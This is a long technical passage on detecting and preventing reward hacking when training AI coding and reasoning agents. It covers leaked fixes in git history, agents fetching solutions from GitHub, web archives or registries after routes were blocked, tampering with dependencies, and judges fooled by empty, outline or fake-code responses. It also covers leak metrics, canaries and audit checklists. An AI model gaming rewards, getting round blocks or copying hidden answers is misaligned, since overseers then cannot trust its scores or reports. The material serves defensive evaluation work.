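A sudden rise in one score can prompt the same kind of search. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run of Laguna M.1, a model from the coding-model company Poolside, in which the score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend. The new score of about 64% would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Other benchmarks showed no similar gain, so the team suspected an exploit. They found that the task images, the prepared file systems in which the agents work, still contained the projects' later history, including the fixes.

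The comparison with other benchmarks made this leak easy to notice. If those benchmarks had leaked in the same way, all the scores might have risen together and looked like progress. Adams and colleagues did find the same fault in Multi-SWE-bench, another benchmark of this type. A gradual rise in the score, as the policy learned to use the leak, would also have been harder to spot than a jump over one weekend.

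### Where the answers were

In the 60 Avalon-M1 environments that returned some form of the reference, the leaked text could be the answer itself, a grading rubric or the names of hidden tests. In SWE-rebench V2, a collection of software tasks, the response to every failed submission listed the name and status of each hidden test. A test's name contains much less information than a solution, but it may describe the behaviour the test expects.

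Metadata leaked answers when an environment turned a whole tool result into text for the model, including fields the model was not supposed to see. Exception messages leaked answers because environments show them to agents so the agents can retry. The repaired environments report only correctness, scores and counts.

Fourteen environments left a solution where the agent could recover it, or had a grader that relied on files the agent could change. This group may overlap with the 60. Both figures count environments that needed a repair, so they don't measure how often the policy used the leaks.

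Several environments had mounted the hidden tests in the agent's own file system. They now copy the tests into a random directory when the agent submits and delete them afterwards. Reference answers stay on a server outside the sandbox, the isolated system where the agent runs commands.

Version history can leak answers because most software-repair tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed. Whoever builds the task resets the project to just before the fix, but git, the version-control program, may still hold the later changes. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, two collections of such tasks, included the full history. In 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the finished implementation was still on the main branch.

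SWE-smith, which plants bugs in working code, left each bug as an uncommitted change, so a model could use git to see exactly what had changed and restore the original. Zarov and colleagues now rebuild each repository so that nothing after the task's starting commit is reachable. For planted bugs, the working version from before that commit must also be removed.

Even after git is cleaned, the model can still find the code if it also exists elsewhere. *Maco-RL* reports copies in build folders, installed versions of the project and parallel source directories. In one case, the model copied the implementation from a build folder into the directory where it was supposed to write its own. The developers removed all three kinds of copy.

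In forecasting and trading tasks, the date of the data matters more than the file it came from. Any data from after the agent's first decision is a leak, even if the agent obtained it through a normal query.

### When one route closes

After Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from OpenSWE, the policy started getting the fixes from the network. In one audit, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the relevant code change from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. They earned nearly nine tenths of the total reward, so training on these tasks mostly reinforced copying. In SWE-rebench V2, the policy earned 19 full rewards, 11 of them through network fetches.

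Other developers have also seen agents switch to new routes when old ones are blocked. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes environments without other branches, tags or links to the original repository. Later in training, agents tried to reconnect the project to GitHub or download its history again. At Poolside, agents switched from the local history to GitHub. After the team blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives, another code host and package registries, which distribute released software. Some of these attempts failed.

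*The Verification Horizon* explains the pattern by distinguishing leaks already in the environment from look-ups that depend on how the agent chooses to gather information. A developer can remove the existing leaks before training, but look-ups can appear as the policy changes.

If a policy can obtain a fix in three ways and a developer blocks one, the policy is likely to switch to the other two, because copying through them still earns full reward. Copying also still gets its largest advantage on the problems that the policy cannot otherwise solve.

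The Qwen developers responded with a rule that blocks any tool call containing both a repository link and a network keyword such as "git", "curl" or "wget". The agent is told which action was prohibited. According to the report, manual inspection confirmed that the rule effectively eliminated the hacking. But the rule would not block a download command that contains no repository link, such as when Poolside's agents tried to download another release of a package from a registry.

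Zarov and colleagues recommend closing "the property, not the symptom". For a repair task, the property might be that the agent cannot obtain any version of the project that contains the fix. This covers git, GitHub, copies of the project under other owners, package registries and routes the policy hasn't tried yet, whereas a list of blocked commands covers only the routes somebody has already seen or imagined.

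Their network rules show how much work this takes. Each environment allows only the hosts, paths and types of request that its task needs. It must also block the task's own project on allowed hosts. For tasks in the Go programming language, the public package server provides any later version of the project, and copies under other owners carry the same releases, so the server and the copies needed their own rules. A proxy outside the sandbox enforces the rules, so the agent cannot change them. Setup often needs wider access, so the environment switches to stricter rules just before the agent's first command.

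Even a rule about a property can be too narrow. For example, the policy got around the rule "no later commits in the local repository" by using the network. Strict rules can also block legitimate work, so the proxy has a mode that logs the requests it would deny but lets them through.

Adams and colleagues doubt that environment design can close every route to the answers. Many tasks need the web, and searching it is a skill they want agents to have. In one graphics task, an agent found a published program that had inspired the task but was not a direct copy of the solution, and the researchers did not think this could be dismissed as cheating. Instructing agents not to copy solutions reduced hacking in early tests but did not eliminate it.

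When a task needs only a few known packages, blocking access to everything else is practical. When a task requires open search, some routes will stay open, and the developer has to monitor how the agent uses them. Poolside combined blocking and monitoring for its published results. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company removed the leaked history from the task images, ran a judge model over every evaluation run and added manual review. It found no significant hacking, although the judge was built to detect already known strategies.

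Cutting off the network can also move the problem elsewhere. When Dan and colleagues blocked agents from contacting anything except the model itself, some tampered with the stored packages that the project depends on. A verifier running in the same sandbox would use the altered packages, but the submitted patch would not show the change. The researchers now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the task and grade it there.

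### How much a route contributes

Rerunning tasks with a route blocked shows how much of the score depended on that route, but not how often the policy used it. Before they restricted the network, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, so the change in score would reflect at most 114 of the 351 copies.

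An audit at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found the same gap. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an agent read 731 sessions of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without seeing which had passed. The agent judged that 63% of the successful sessions had retrieved the fix. Across all sessions, 57% found the fix on the public web and 9% found it in the git history. Removing the history and restricting network access lowered the score from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could solve many of the tasks whose fixes it had copied. The stricter setup still allowed access to package registries, so the lower score may also include some copying.

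The drop in score may matter most for a benchmark, but in training the number of copied solutions matters too, because a policy that copies a fix is rewarded for copying even if it could have worked out the fix itself. Jain also found that the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, so an environment that seemed safe with one model may need another audit when a stronger one trains in it.

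### An audit checklist

1. List everything the policy can read or run, and everything that only the verifier should have. Keep reference answers outside the sandbox and bring in hidden tests only for grading.
2. Search prompts, metadata and demonstrations for the hidden material. Plant a few known leaks beforehand to confirm that the search works, and compare instructions with reference solutions to catch leaks in other words.
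3. Submit wrong and malformed answers on purpose. Read exactly what the policy would get back, and check whether it could submit again.
4. For repository tasks, remove every version that contains the solution from git, then look for build folders, installed copies and duplicate source directories.
5. Deny network access by default and allow what the task needs. Deny the task's own project on every allowed host, and apply the rules before the agent's first command.
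6. Grade in a clean copy of the environment. Confirm that the reference solution passes and an empty submission fails, as Dan and colleagues did for all 642 tasks in their final set.
7. During training, run the four checks every few days and confirm findings in the raw logs. Investigate any jump that appears on only one benchmark.
8. When a leak turns up, look for the same kind in every environment. Start with routes that work on many tasks, since training may turn these into a general habit.
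9. After each repair, audit the same tasks again to see where the policy looks next. The Qwen Team does this after every training interval, reviewing mainly rollouts that passed or triggered its monitor, and adds recurring new patterns to the monitor before the next round.

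## Matching responses against the reference, the system prompt and tool output

An audit of the environment produces a list of hidden texts that the policy could have reached. The easiest way to check whether a response used one of them is to compare the wording. A program can do this for every rollout, and a person can verify any match by reading the two passages side by side.

### Measuring copied text

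*TeachBack*, a self-distillation method, includes a full procedure for the comparison. Its designers wanted to measure how heavily a model relied on a reference solution in its prompt. They chose which prompts contained the solution, so they knew whether each response came from a prompt that included it. A developer inspecting rollouts usually doesn't know this.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Split the hidden text, the problem and the response's reasoning into tokens, and list all runs of four tokens and all runs of eight in each.
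2. Delete from the hidden text's list every run that also occurs in the problem. A response that repeats "the number of positive divisors of 360" has only restated the question.
3. Count how many of the response's runs are on the remaining list, including repeats, and divide by the total number of runs in the response. This gives one copy share for four-grams and one for eight-grams.
4. Combine the two into a content score between 0 and 100.
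5. Search the response for phrases such as "the reference says", and add a fixed amount if at least one occurs.

The two formulas are:

content score = 100 × (0.35 × four-gram copy share + 0.65 × eight-gram copy share)

combined score = 0.80 × content score + 20 if the response contains a listed phrase

For example, a response of 203 tokens has 200 four-grams and 196 eight-grams. If 60 of the four-grams and 20 of the eight-grams match, the copy shares are 0.30 and about 0.10, and the content score is 100 × (0.105 + 0.066), or about 17. The combined score is about 14 without a listed phrase and about 34 with a single "the reference says", so the phrase contributes more than all the copied text.

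The two counts also give a rough idea of how the copying is spread out. If the 20 matching eight-grams come from one passage, that passage is 27 tokens long and accounts for 24 of the matching four-grams. The other 36 four-grams are short matches elsewhere, which could be copied fragments or ordinary mathematical wording. The longest matching passage is therefore worth printing next to the score.

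Length affects the score too, because the response's own n-grams are the denominator. In a response of 2,000 tokens, the same 27-token passage gives an eight-gram share of only 1%. This makes one *TeachBack* result hard to interpret. Between steps 50 and 250 of training, responses written with the reference in view grew by about 1,900 tokens on average, and their content score fell by 2.8 points. The model may have copied less, or copied the same amount into longer responses.

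### Why phrase lists fail

*TeachBack* used these scores to compare nine ways of prompting Qwen3-4B, a small language model. For each prompt, the model generated four responses to each of 256 mathematics problems, or 1,024 responses.

One prompt contained only the problem. The "working notes" prompts added the last part of the reference solution as optional notes and told the model not to copy their wording. The "reference" prompt presented the same kind of text as an authoritative solution, and the "history" prompt placed it in an earlier message from the model. The "instruction" prompt gave the full solution and told the model to write a self-contained solution without mentioning the source. The "answer only" prompt gave only the final answer.

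| Prompt | Share of solution shown | Content score | Responses with a listed phrase | Combined score | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0% | not defined | 5.66% | not defined | 7,459 |
| Working notes | 25% | 16.09 | 21.78% | 17.23 | 4,210 |
| Working notes | 50% | 21.42 | 11.91% | 19.52 | 3,606 |
| Working notes | 75% | 24.91 | 7.62% | 21.45 | 3,308 |
| Working notes | 100% | 32.04 | 2.54% | 26.14 | 2,719 |
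| Reference | 50% | 21.26 | 73.05% | 31.62 | 3,391 |
| History | 50% | 21.71 | 1.46% | 17.66 | 4,045 |
| Instruction | 100% | 28.06 | 0.29% | 22.50 | 1,314 |
| Answer only | answer, no reasoning | 88.28 (a different measure) | 86.23% | 87.87 | 6,488 |

The phrase check did worst on the most important cases, the responses that the model wrote from the full solution after being told not to mention it. It flagged three of these 1,024 responses (0.29%), compared with 58 of the 1,024 responses written without a reference (5.66%). Its list includes "reference", "according to" and "provided solution", which can all occur in ordinary mathematical writing. Length explains part of the difference, since the responses without a reference were more than five times as long and so more likely to contain a listed phrase by accident.

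A stricter list did not help. It flagged a response only if the response credited a step or an answer to the supplied material, and it caught three of the responses written from the full solution and four of those written without one.

Three prompts showed the same half of the solution but described it differently. Their content scores were almost identical, between 21.26 and 21.71, but their phrase rates ranged from 1.46% to 73.05%, so the phrase check mostly measured how the prompt described the text rather than copying. In the working-notes prompts, as the share of the solution shown grew from a quarter to the whole, the content score doubled while the phrase rate fell from about 22% to under 3%.

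This also makes the combined score a poor detector. It ranks the "reference" responses, written from half a solution, above both sets of responses written from a full one. That may be acceptable for *TeachBack*, since talk about a reference is itself unwanted in text from which another model will learn. Someone looking for copied answers should look at the two numbers separately. A phrase hit is a reason to read the response, but the lack of one isn't evidence that the model worked honestly. During reinforcement learning, a penalty on the phrase alone would probably teach the policy to drop the phrase and keep copying.

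The copy scores were more robust. Responses written with instructions to hide their source still scored 28.06, the second-highest among the prompts that included any reasoning.

But *TeachBack* leaves the content score undefined for the problem-only responses, so the table doesn't show how much an honest solution overlaps with the reference by chance. Two people who count the divisors of 360 will both write its factorisation as 2³ × 3² × 5, and deleting the problem's own wording doesn't remove that overlap. A developer can measure this baseline by collecting rollouts from an environment without the hidden text and scoring them against that text. Only scores well above the baseline suggest copying.

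### Paraphrase and short answers

A policy can avoid a match by paraphrasing. If the hidden solution contains "multiply the exponents after adding one to each" and the response contains "raise every exponent by 1, then take the product", the two share no four-gram, so the copy share is zero.

Some detectors compare meaning instead, by turning each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and measuring how close the lists are. This catches paraphr 

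ase, but two correct solutions to the same problem also mean nearly the same thing, so high similarity to the reference may show only that the response is correct.

Better evidence of copying is a response that shares details with the reference that the problem does not require, such as an unusual variable name, a misspelling or an unnecessary step. A model that solved the problem itself is unlikely to reproduce these.

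A short reference answer such as 24 can't contain a four-gram, so its copy share is always zero, but searching for the number alone flags every correct response. For the "answer only" prompt, *TeachBack* replaces the n-gram score with 100 if the response's final answer matches the supplied one and 0 otherwise. The resulting score of 88.28 is the percentage of responses that gave the supplied answer, whether the model copied it or worked it out.

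The string comparison also undercounts agreement, presumably because it rejects equivalent pairs such as 1/2 and 0.5. A checker that recognises equivalent expressions accepted 94.34% of the same responses.

Text matching can therefore find a copied derivation but not a copied number. If a response gives only the number 24, evidence of copying has to come from the session log or from a test of whether the policy could have derived the answer.

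### Asking a judge model whether a text reveals the answer

A judge model can recognise an answer written in a different form, which string matching cannot. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) used one to check a model's hints. They trained the hint writer, which has 7 billion parameters, to write up to ten hints per mathematics problem. A larger model, which they did not train, then tried to solve the problem with each hint. The hint writer's reward depended on how often the larger model succeeded, so it could have earned a high reward by solving the problem and putting the answer in a hint.

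The risk was real because small models could solve some of these problems. Labiad and colleagues trained another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model to answer directly, and its first attempt was right 16.3% of the time on problems the larger model had failed 128 times in a row.

They rejected exact string matching because a short answer often turns up by coincidence. If the answer is 24, a search would also flag a hint about the year 2024. Their judge received the correct answer and one hint, but not the problem, with these instructions:

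- Reply "yes" if the hint states the answer, or a value or expression mathematically equivalent to it.
- Reply "no" if the hint gives only methods, strategies, intuitions, reformulations or partial setups.
- Do not try to solve the problem, and reply with "yes" or "no" only.

Three features of this design are worth copying. The judge checks one hint at a time, which identifies the hint that leaked. Its one-word replies are easy to count. It also must not solve the problem, because a judge that tries to could mistake a good hint for a revealed answer.

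The judge flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the 1,000 test problems had at least one flagged hint. Training raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts to 39.2%, compared with 19.0% without hints. Even if leakage explained every success on the flagged problems, it would account for only about 3 points of the 20-point difference.

Labiad and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that this "proves" leakage cannot explain the gains, since they give no error rate for the judge, which was the same model that produced and graded the answers. Still, for leakage to explain the whole gain, the judge would have to have missed it on about 170 more problems.

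The prompt is designed to exclude answer-equivalent leakage. A hint that named the three factors to multiply would count as a partial setup and get a "no". That may be the right choice for hints, but a developer who wants to catch such cases needs to ask instead whether the text states a result from which the answer follows in one step.

The question also works only for text that should not contain the answer, such as hints, task instructions, error messages and feedback. An ordinary rollout should end with the answer, so the judge would flag every correct one. To check rollouts, the judge also needs the hidden text and must look for details that the policy could not have taken from the problem or worked out itself.

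Judge models can also be manipulated. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) describes a security benchmark built from attacks that players submitted in a game called Gandalf. Its designers scored the game with word matching rather than judge models, because players could have attacked the judge instead of the target. A policy under training could also exploit a judge whose verdict affects its reward.

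### Measuring how much of a system prompt appears

System prompts are longer than most reference answers, and a response may reproduce only part of the prompt. Most methods for measuring such copying come from security research. The 2025 survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* traces the term "prompt leakage" to Perez and Ribeiro, who studied users trying to make an application print its instructions.

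*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested 1,200 deployed applications on six commercial platforms and found prompt leaks in 81% to 93.5% of them, depending on the platform. Because the researchers did not have the true prompts, they sent each query ten times, looked for consistent content in at least seven replies and had two people review each case. The results show that models can readily reproduce their instructions, but the queries were hostile, so the rates don't predict how often a policy would expose grading notes unprompted.

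A developer who trains a policy has the system prompt and can compare it directly. The usual measure is ROUGE-L recall, which *PSM* (2025) defines as:

recall = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the system prompt

A common subsequence is a list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, but not necessarily next to each other. Suppose the 12-word grading note is "Award full marks for a factorisation and a final value of 24", and a response contains "The notes award marks for a prime factorisation and a value of 24". Ten of the note's words appear in the response in the same order, so recall is 10/12, or 0.83. The two sentences have no four-gram in common, so the copy share would be zero.

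Recall is divided by the length of the system prompt, so unrelated text in the response can't lower it but can raise it, because common words such as "the" and "of" will match in order in any long response. *Breaking Agent Backbones* allows for this by subtracting 0.1 from the score and rescaling, which turns 0.83 into 0.81. A fixed correction is unlikely to be enough for a rollout of several thousand words. Comparing the prompt with one short stretch of the response at a time limits accidental matches.

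Dividing the hidden text into parts also helps. *LeakDojo* (2026) measures leaks from systems that retrieve documents for a model, and counts a leak when recall exceeds 0.5 for at least one retrieved passage, so a response could quote a third of a passage word for word without counting as a leak. In a 500-word system prompt, the one sentence that gives the answer matters more than the rest, so each sentence of the grading notes should get its own score.

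The same responses can score very differently on different measures of leakage. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports four measures for applications protected by a defence called AdvGuard. On one dataset, the exact-match score was 0.00 and the substring score 0.01, but semantic similarity was 0.33 and ROUGE-L was 0.27. The higher scores could reflect partial leaks or the normal overlap between texts on the same subject. Scoring responses from a model that never saw the prompt would help distinguish the two.

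### Canaries

A canary is a unique string that a developer places in a hidden text to make copying easy to recognise. Unlike ordinary prose, a long random string will almost never appear in a response by accident.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, searches for a 28-character canary in two stages. The first looks for the exact string, ignoring case and extra spaces. The second slides a 28-character window over the text and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each window into the canary. A copy with one wrong character has a similarity of 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96, so the check can still find it.

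The benchmark publishes the canary string in its public repository and also attaches it to every private test item. A model that outputs the string may have trained on the public files, which is ordinary contamination. The string points to a leak of the private items only if the model's developers never had access to the repository. A different canary in each place would avoid this ambiguity. In a training environment, separate canaries in the system prompt, the answer file and the hidden tests would show which of them the text came from.

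Searching for a canary during generation also makes it possible to stop a response before the model finishes writing it. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) checks the output in blocks at least as long as the canary, and searches each block together with the previous one to catch a canary split between them. For finished rollouts, an ordinary search of the whole text is enough.

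A canary check fails when the model copies the useful text but leaves out the marker. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff, two security tools, and found that the default versions detected none of the prompt leaks in its attacks. The paper also notes that a model can disguise the instructions, for instance with a simple code, which defeats any check that looks only for plain language.

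For leaked answers, it is better to search the tool output as well as the response. If a policy prints an answer file and copies only the answer, 24, the response contains no canary, but the output of the print command does, which shows that the policy opened the file. For the system prompt, only a canary in the response is informative, because the policy sees that prompt in every rollout.

### Matching against tool output

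Tool output can be the main source of copied answers. *Maco-RL* describes an early training run in which agents in one coding environment recovered reference code in 12.33% of all sessions and 42.84% of rewarded sessions.

Finding such sessions takes two comparisons. Comparing each tool output with the reference shows whether the agent saw the solution. Comparing that tool output with the submission shows whether the agent reused the output's wording. If only the first comparison finds a match, the agent may have seen the solution and rewritten it.

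A match with tool output should count only if the text appeared there before the agent first wrote it. An agent that writes its own fix and then prints the file will produce tool output that matches its submission, and if the fix happens to resemble the reference, both comparisons will flag it. For code, the matcher also has to ignore text found in the problem statement or in any file the task supplied, since a patch often repeats the lines around a change.

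Checking only the visible reply can miss a leak. *Breaking Agent Backbones* applies each measure to a chosen part of the output, such as the whole reply or one field of a tool call. In one of its tests, the attacker tries to make a desktop assistant copy a private chat into the "notes" field of a weather tool. Similarly, a policy could put a copied answer only in the tool call that submits its work.

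The matcher also needs a record of who wrote each piece of text. Verma describes a training system that passed a session to the reward function as one long string, so the function had to find the tool results by the markers around them. A policy that writes such a marker could make its own words look like tool output, so labels from the software that ran the session are more reliable.

### Telling quotation from exposure

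In search tasks, the model is supposed to reuse tool output. Verma's search agent received a "grounding" reward when its answer overlapped with the passages it had retrieved, which discouraged guessing from memory. In *R-Search* (2025), the model writes out the evidence it finds in retrieved documents, and training deliberately reinforces that text.

The amount of overlap therefore cannot separate legitimate quotation from a leak. A workable rule looks at the source:

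- If the task supplied the text for this use, the match is quotation, however long it is. This covers the problem, documents the agent has to search and the output of a simulator it has to run.
- If the text occurs only in material meant for the verifier, such as a reference solution, grading notes or hidden tests, the match is exposure. This holds even if the agent obtained it through a permitted tool.
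- If the text occurs in both, the match is not evidence of a leak.
- If the source belongs to neither group, such as a web page from an open search, a person has to decide and record the decision for later sessions.

The second point covers a search engine that returns a page with the benchmark's answers. The agent used the tool as intended, but the page contained answers the agent should not have seen.

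This rule identifies where text came from but doesn't check whether the answer is right. In Verma's run, the agent learned to earn reward for looking well supported. After 1,000 training steps, the grounding measure was about 88%, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from about 27% to 20%.

### Why search agents do not train on retrieved text

The record of who wrote each token is also useful in training. A search session mixes the model's own tokens with documents that a tool inserted, and reinforcement learning should change the probability of only the model's tokens. Training systems therefore apply a mask, which is 1 for each token the model wrote and 0 for each token from outside. *PiCA* (2026) averages its objective over only the tokens with a mask of 1. The retrieved text stays in the context, so the model can still read it.

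Without the mask, a positive advantage would make every token in the session more likely, including those in the documents. In a session with 300 tokens from the model and 2,700 from a search engine, nine tenths of the training signal would come from text the model did not write. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that this teaches the model to generate external content instead of teaching it when and how to search.

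The measured benefit of masking is modest but consistent with that explanation. *Search-R1* (2025), an early paper on training search agents, found that masking made training more stable and improved results for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. *ZeroSearch* (2025) tested one model on seven question-answering benchmarks and reported an average score of 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it. The mask improved scores on five benchmarks and made no difference on the other two.

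The mask limits what the model can learn from a leak, but it doesn't remove the incentive to use one. Suppose an agent prints an answer file, copies the answer, 24, and earns a reward. Even with the mask, training reinforces the command that opened the file and the copied 24, because the model wrote both. Without the mask, training also reinforces the printed contents of the file, so the model may start to memorise answers it has only read.

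Some recent methods train on tool output, because predicting what a command will return may help an agent plan. They generally keep this training separate from the reward. *Model What Matters* (2026) adds a second loss, with its own weight, that trains the model to predict selected tool outputs. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) includes terminal output in supervised training before reinforcement learning begins.

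The weight has to be small. In *ECHO* (2026), the policy stopped improving or got worse at a weight of 0.1. At 0.2, training could collapse into sessions whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) limits the loss's influence by penalising unlikely tokens less heavily and ignoring tokens the model already predicts with confidence.

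This kind of training makes leaked answers riskier because the second loss does not depend on reward, so a session that opens an answer file could teach the model the file's contents even if the submission fails. In *ECHO*, the model memorised the standard warning messages within about 60 training steps. Those warnings recur across tasks, while an answer file usually belongs to one, so answers would probably take longer to learn. Developers who train on tool output should still remove sessions that match hidden material before training, because matching cannot trace an answer that a later rollout gives from memory.

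## Detecting fixed templates and constant answers

Text matching cannot detect a template response, because the response copies no hidden text. The evidence is whether the same response also earns reward on other problems. A response that earns reward regardless of the question cannot be answering it. Training is also most likely to spread this kind of shortcut.

### Empty responses that judge models accept

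After their training run collapsed into openers such as "Thought process:", Zhao and colleagues tested how many judge models would accept such text. They chose ten responses that contain no answer: a space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

The experiment used each fixed response as the answer to every question in five test sets, about 18,000 questions in total. Three sets were mathematical: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder school problems) and AIME (competition problems). Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning covered general subjects. Twelve judges graded the responses. Every yes meant that a judge had accepted a wrong answer, so the experiment needed no human labels.

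| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance | Where the highest rate occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH |
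| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | blank space, NaturalReasoning |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | colon, NaturalReasoning |

The acceptance rates behind these averages vary widely between strings and between test sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH questions but on none of the Multi-subject ones. General-Verifier, which was trained specifically to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME problems but "Solution" on only 0.1%. A developer who tests one string on one dataset could easily miss a combination that a policy later learns to exploit.

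Ordinary validation would also have missed the fault. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the run that collapsed, agreed closely with human graders on 500 normal responses, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty ones. Its Cohen's kappa on the normal responses was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement after correcting for chance. A validation set of normal responses contains hardly any blank ones, but a policy under training will produce them if they are rewarded.

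These rates are a poor guide to how often a current judge would accept a blank space, because they come from older models. The paper first appeared in July 2025, and its newest judge was the May 2025 version of Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-4o and o1 ran through an API version from January 2025. The test is easy to repeat, and anyone who trains against a judge model should run it on the exact model and prompt they use.

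### Repairing the judge

Some obvious remedies were unreliable. Zhao and colleagues let the judges reason before answering and took a majority vote over five verdicts. Average acceptance fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. A larger judge wasn't safer either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters judged well and had low acceptance, but acceptance rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

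Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better in mathematics. With only the response and the reference answer to compare, the 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate dropped from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The paper recommends the change for mathematics but warns that a judge often needs the question in other subjects.

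Zhao and colleagues' more general fix was to retrain the judge. They started with 160,000 responses and verdicts collected by an earlier project. For 20,000 of the project's questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only the first sentence, which typically describes what the solution will do. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original data and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined data. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted the ten test strings only 0.1% of the time, even though none of them appeared in the added data.

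Multi-sub RM, trained from the same base model on the same 160,000 examples but without the added fragments, had an average acceptance rate of 1.1%. Ordinary training as a judge therefore accounts for most of the drop from the base model's 12.6%, although the trained judges also used a different prompt. The fragments mattered most in the worst case, where they reduced acceptance from 11.5% to 2.9%. They had almost no effect on normal grading, with agreement with human graders at 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM.

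The retraining covers text that imitates the beginning of a solution, but Zhao and colleagues leave open whether text from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, could fool the retrained judge.

### Long responses without an answer

*OPD Before RL* (October 2026) shows that a template can also be long and look thorough. In one run, the model responded to a science question about why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting with only an outline. The outline contained instructions to provide a quantitative example, discuss the effect on performance and give a final answer, but the response did none of these. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it 30 out of 30 points.

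To measure how common these outlines were, the experimenters flagged every response with at least five bullet points that began with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896 of reinforcement learning, this rule flagged 42.6% of responses. The experimenters then had the same judge regrade the answers and told it to look for evidence that the requested content was present. The mean score fell from 0.677 to 0.362, so the judge could often recognise a missing answer when instructed to check for one.

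The bullet rule finds responses worth regrading, but it cannot establish that a response is bad. For example, a user who asks how to prepare a talk should get bullet points that begin with "Discuss".

A second run produced the claims of rubric compliance mentioned earlier. One response to a physics problem stated that it contained a full derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and it got full marks. At step 600, a search for such claims flagged 75.2% of responses. Regrading the flagged responses with new instructions lowered the overall mean from 0.830 to 0.422. A mechanical check then removed credit where the judge's supporting quotation was missing from the response, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. This lowered the mean only slightly, to 0.404.

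By that point, all eight responses had full rubric marks in 41.2% of the groups, so the rubric reward could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones in those groups. A rising share of such groups is worth a separate alarm because it can mean either that the problems have become easy or that the judge is giving full marks to bad responses.

An agent can also overwhelm a judge with text that looks technical. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone on which agents handle email, calendars and messages. Its verifier uses rules to compare exact values, such as email identifiers, and a judge model to assess free text. In search tasks, it checks only the agent's final message to the user. During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill that message with strings that resembled increasingly complex code. In one task, the agent was supposed to name the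 contact with the most calendar events. The judge accepted a response that contained complicated nested conditions for counting events but no name.

Froger and colleagues had the judge answer a second, task-independent question about the message's style, and report that this stopped the exploit. They had also been testing the verifier with altered reference actions, but note that such tests catch only behaviour somebody has anticipated. A list of empty strings has the same limit, since nobody would have thought to include nested calendar code.

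### When the reward pays for format

A verifier with a simple rule can also reward responses that lack substance if the rule measures the wrong thing. One small experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems. The prompt asked for the final answer inside a pair of tags, and the reward checked only whether the tags were there.

The share of responses with correct tags rose from 0.438 to 0.968 within 20 steps and was 1.000 by step 100, so the reward curve showed a perfect result. Over the same steps, accuracy, measured from the last number in the response, fell from 0.228 to 0.060 and then to 0.025.

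A mixed reward, weighted 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, avoided this. Format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. Each version ran only once and used 50 evaluation problems, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. The collapse under the format reward is too large to be noise, and tracking accuracy separately from the reward would have made it obvious.

### Constant answers and the floors they create

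A constant answer is harder to recognize as an error, because the verifier may be right every time it accepts one. If most test cases have the same correct response, a policy can earn much of the reward by always giving that response. The score a policy can reach this way is called a floor.

Zarov and colleagues found floors in 16 of their environments. In one, the agent had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, which was 75% of the best honest result. The audit detected this because 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score.

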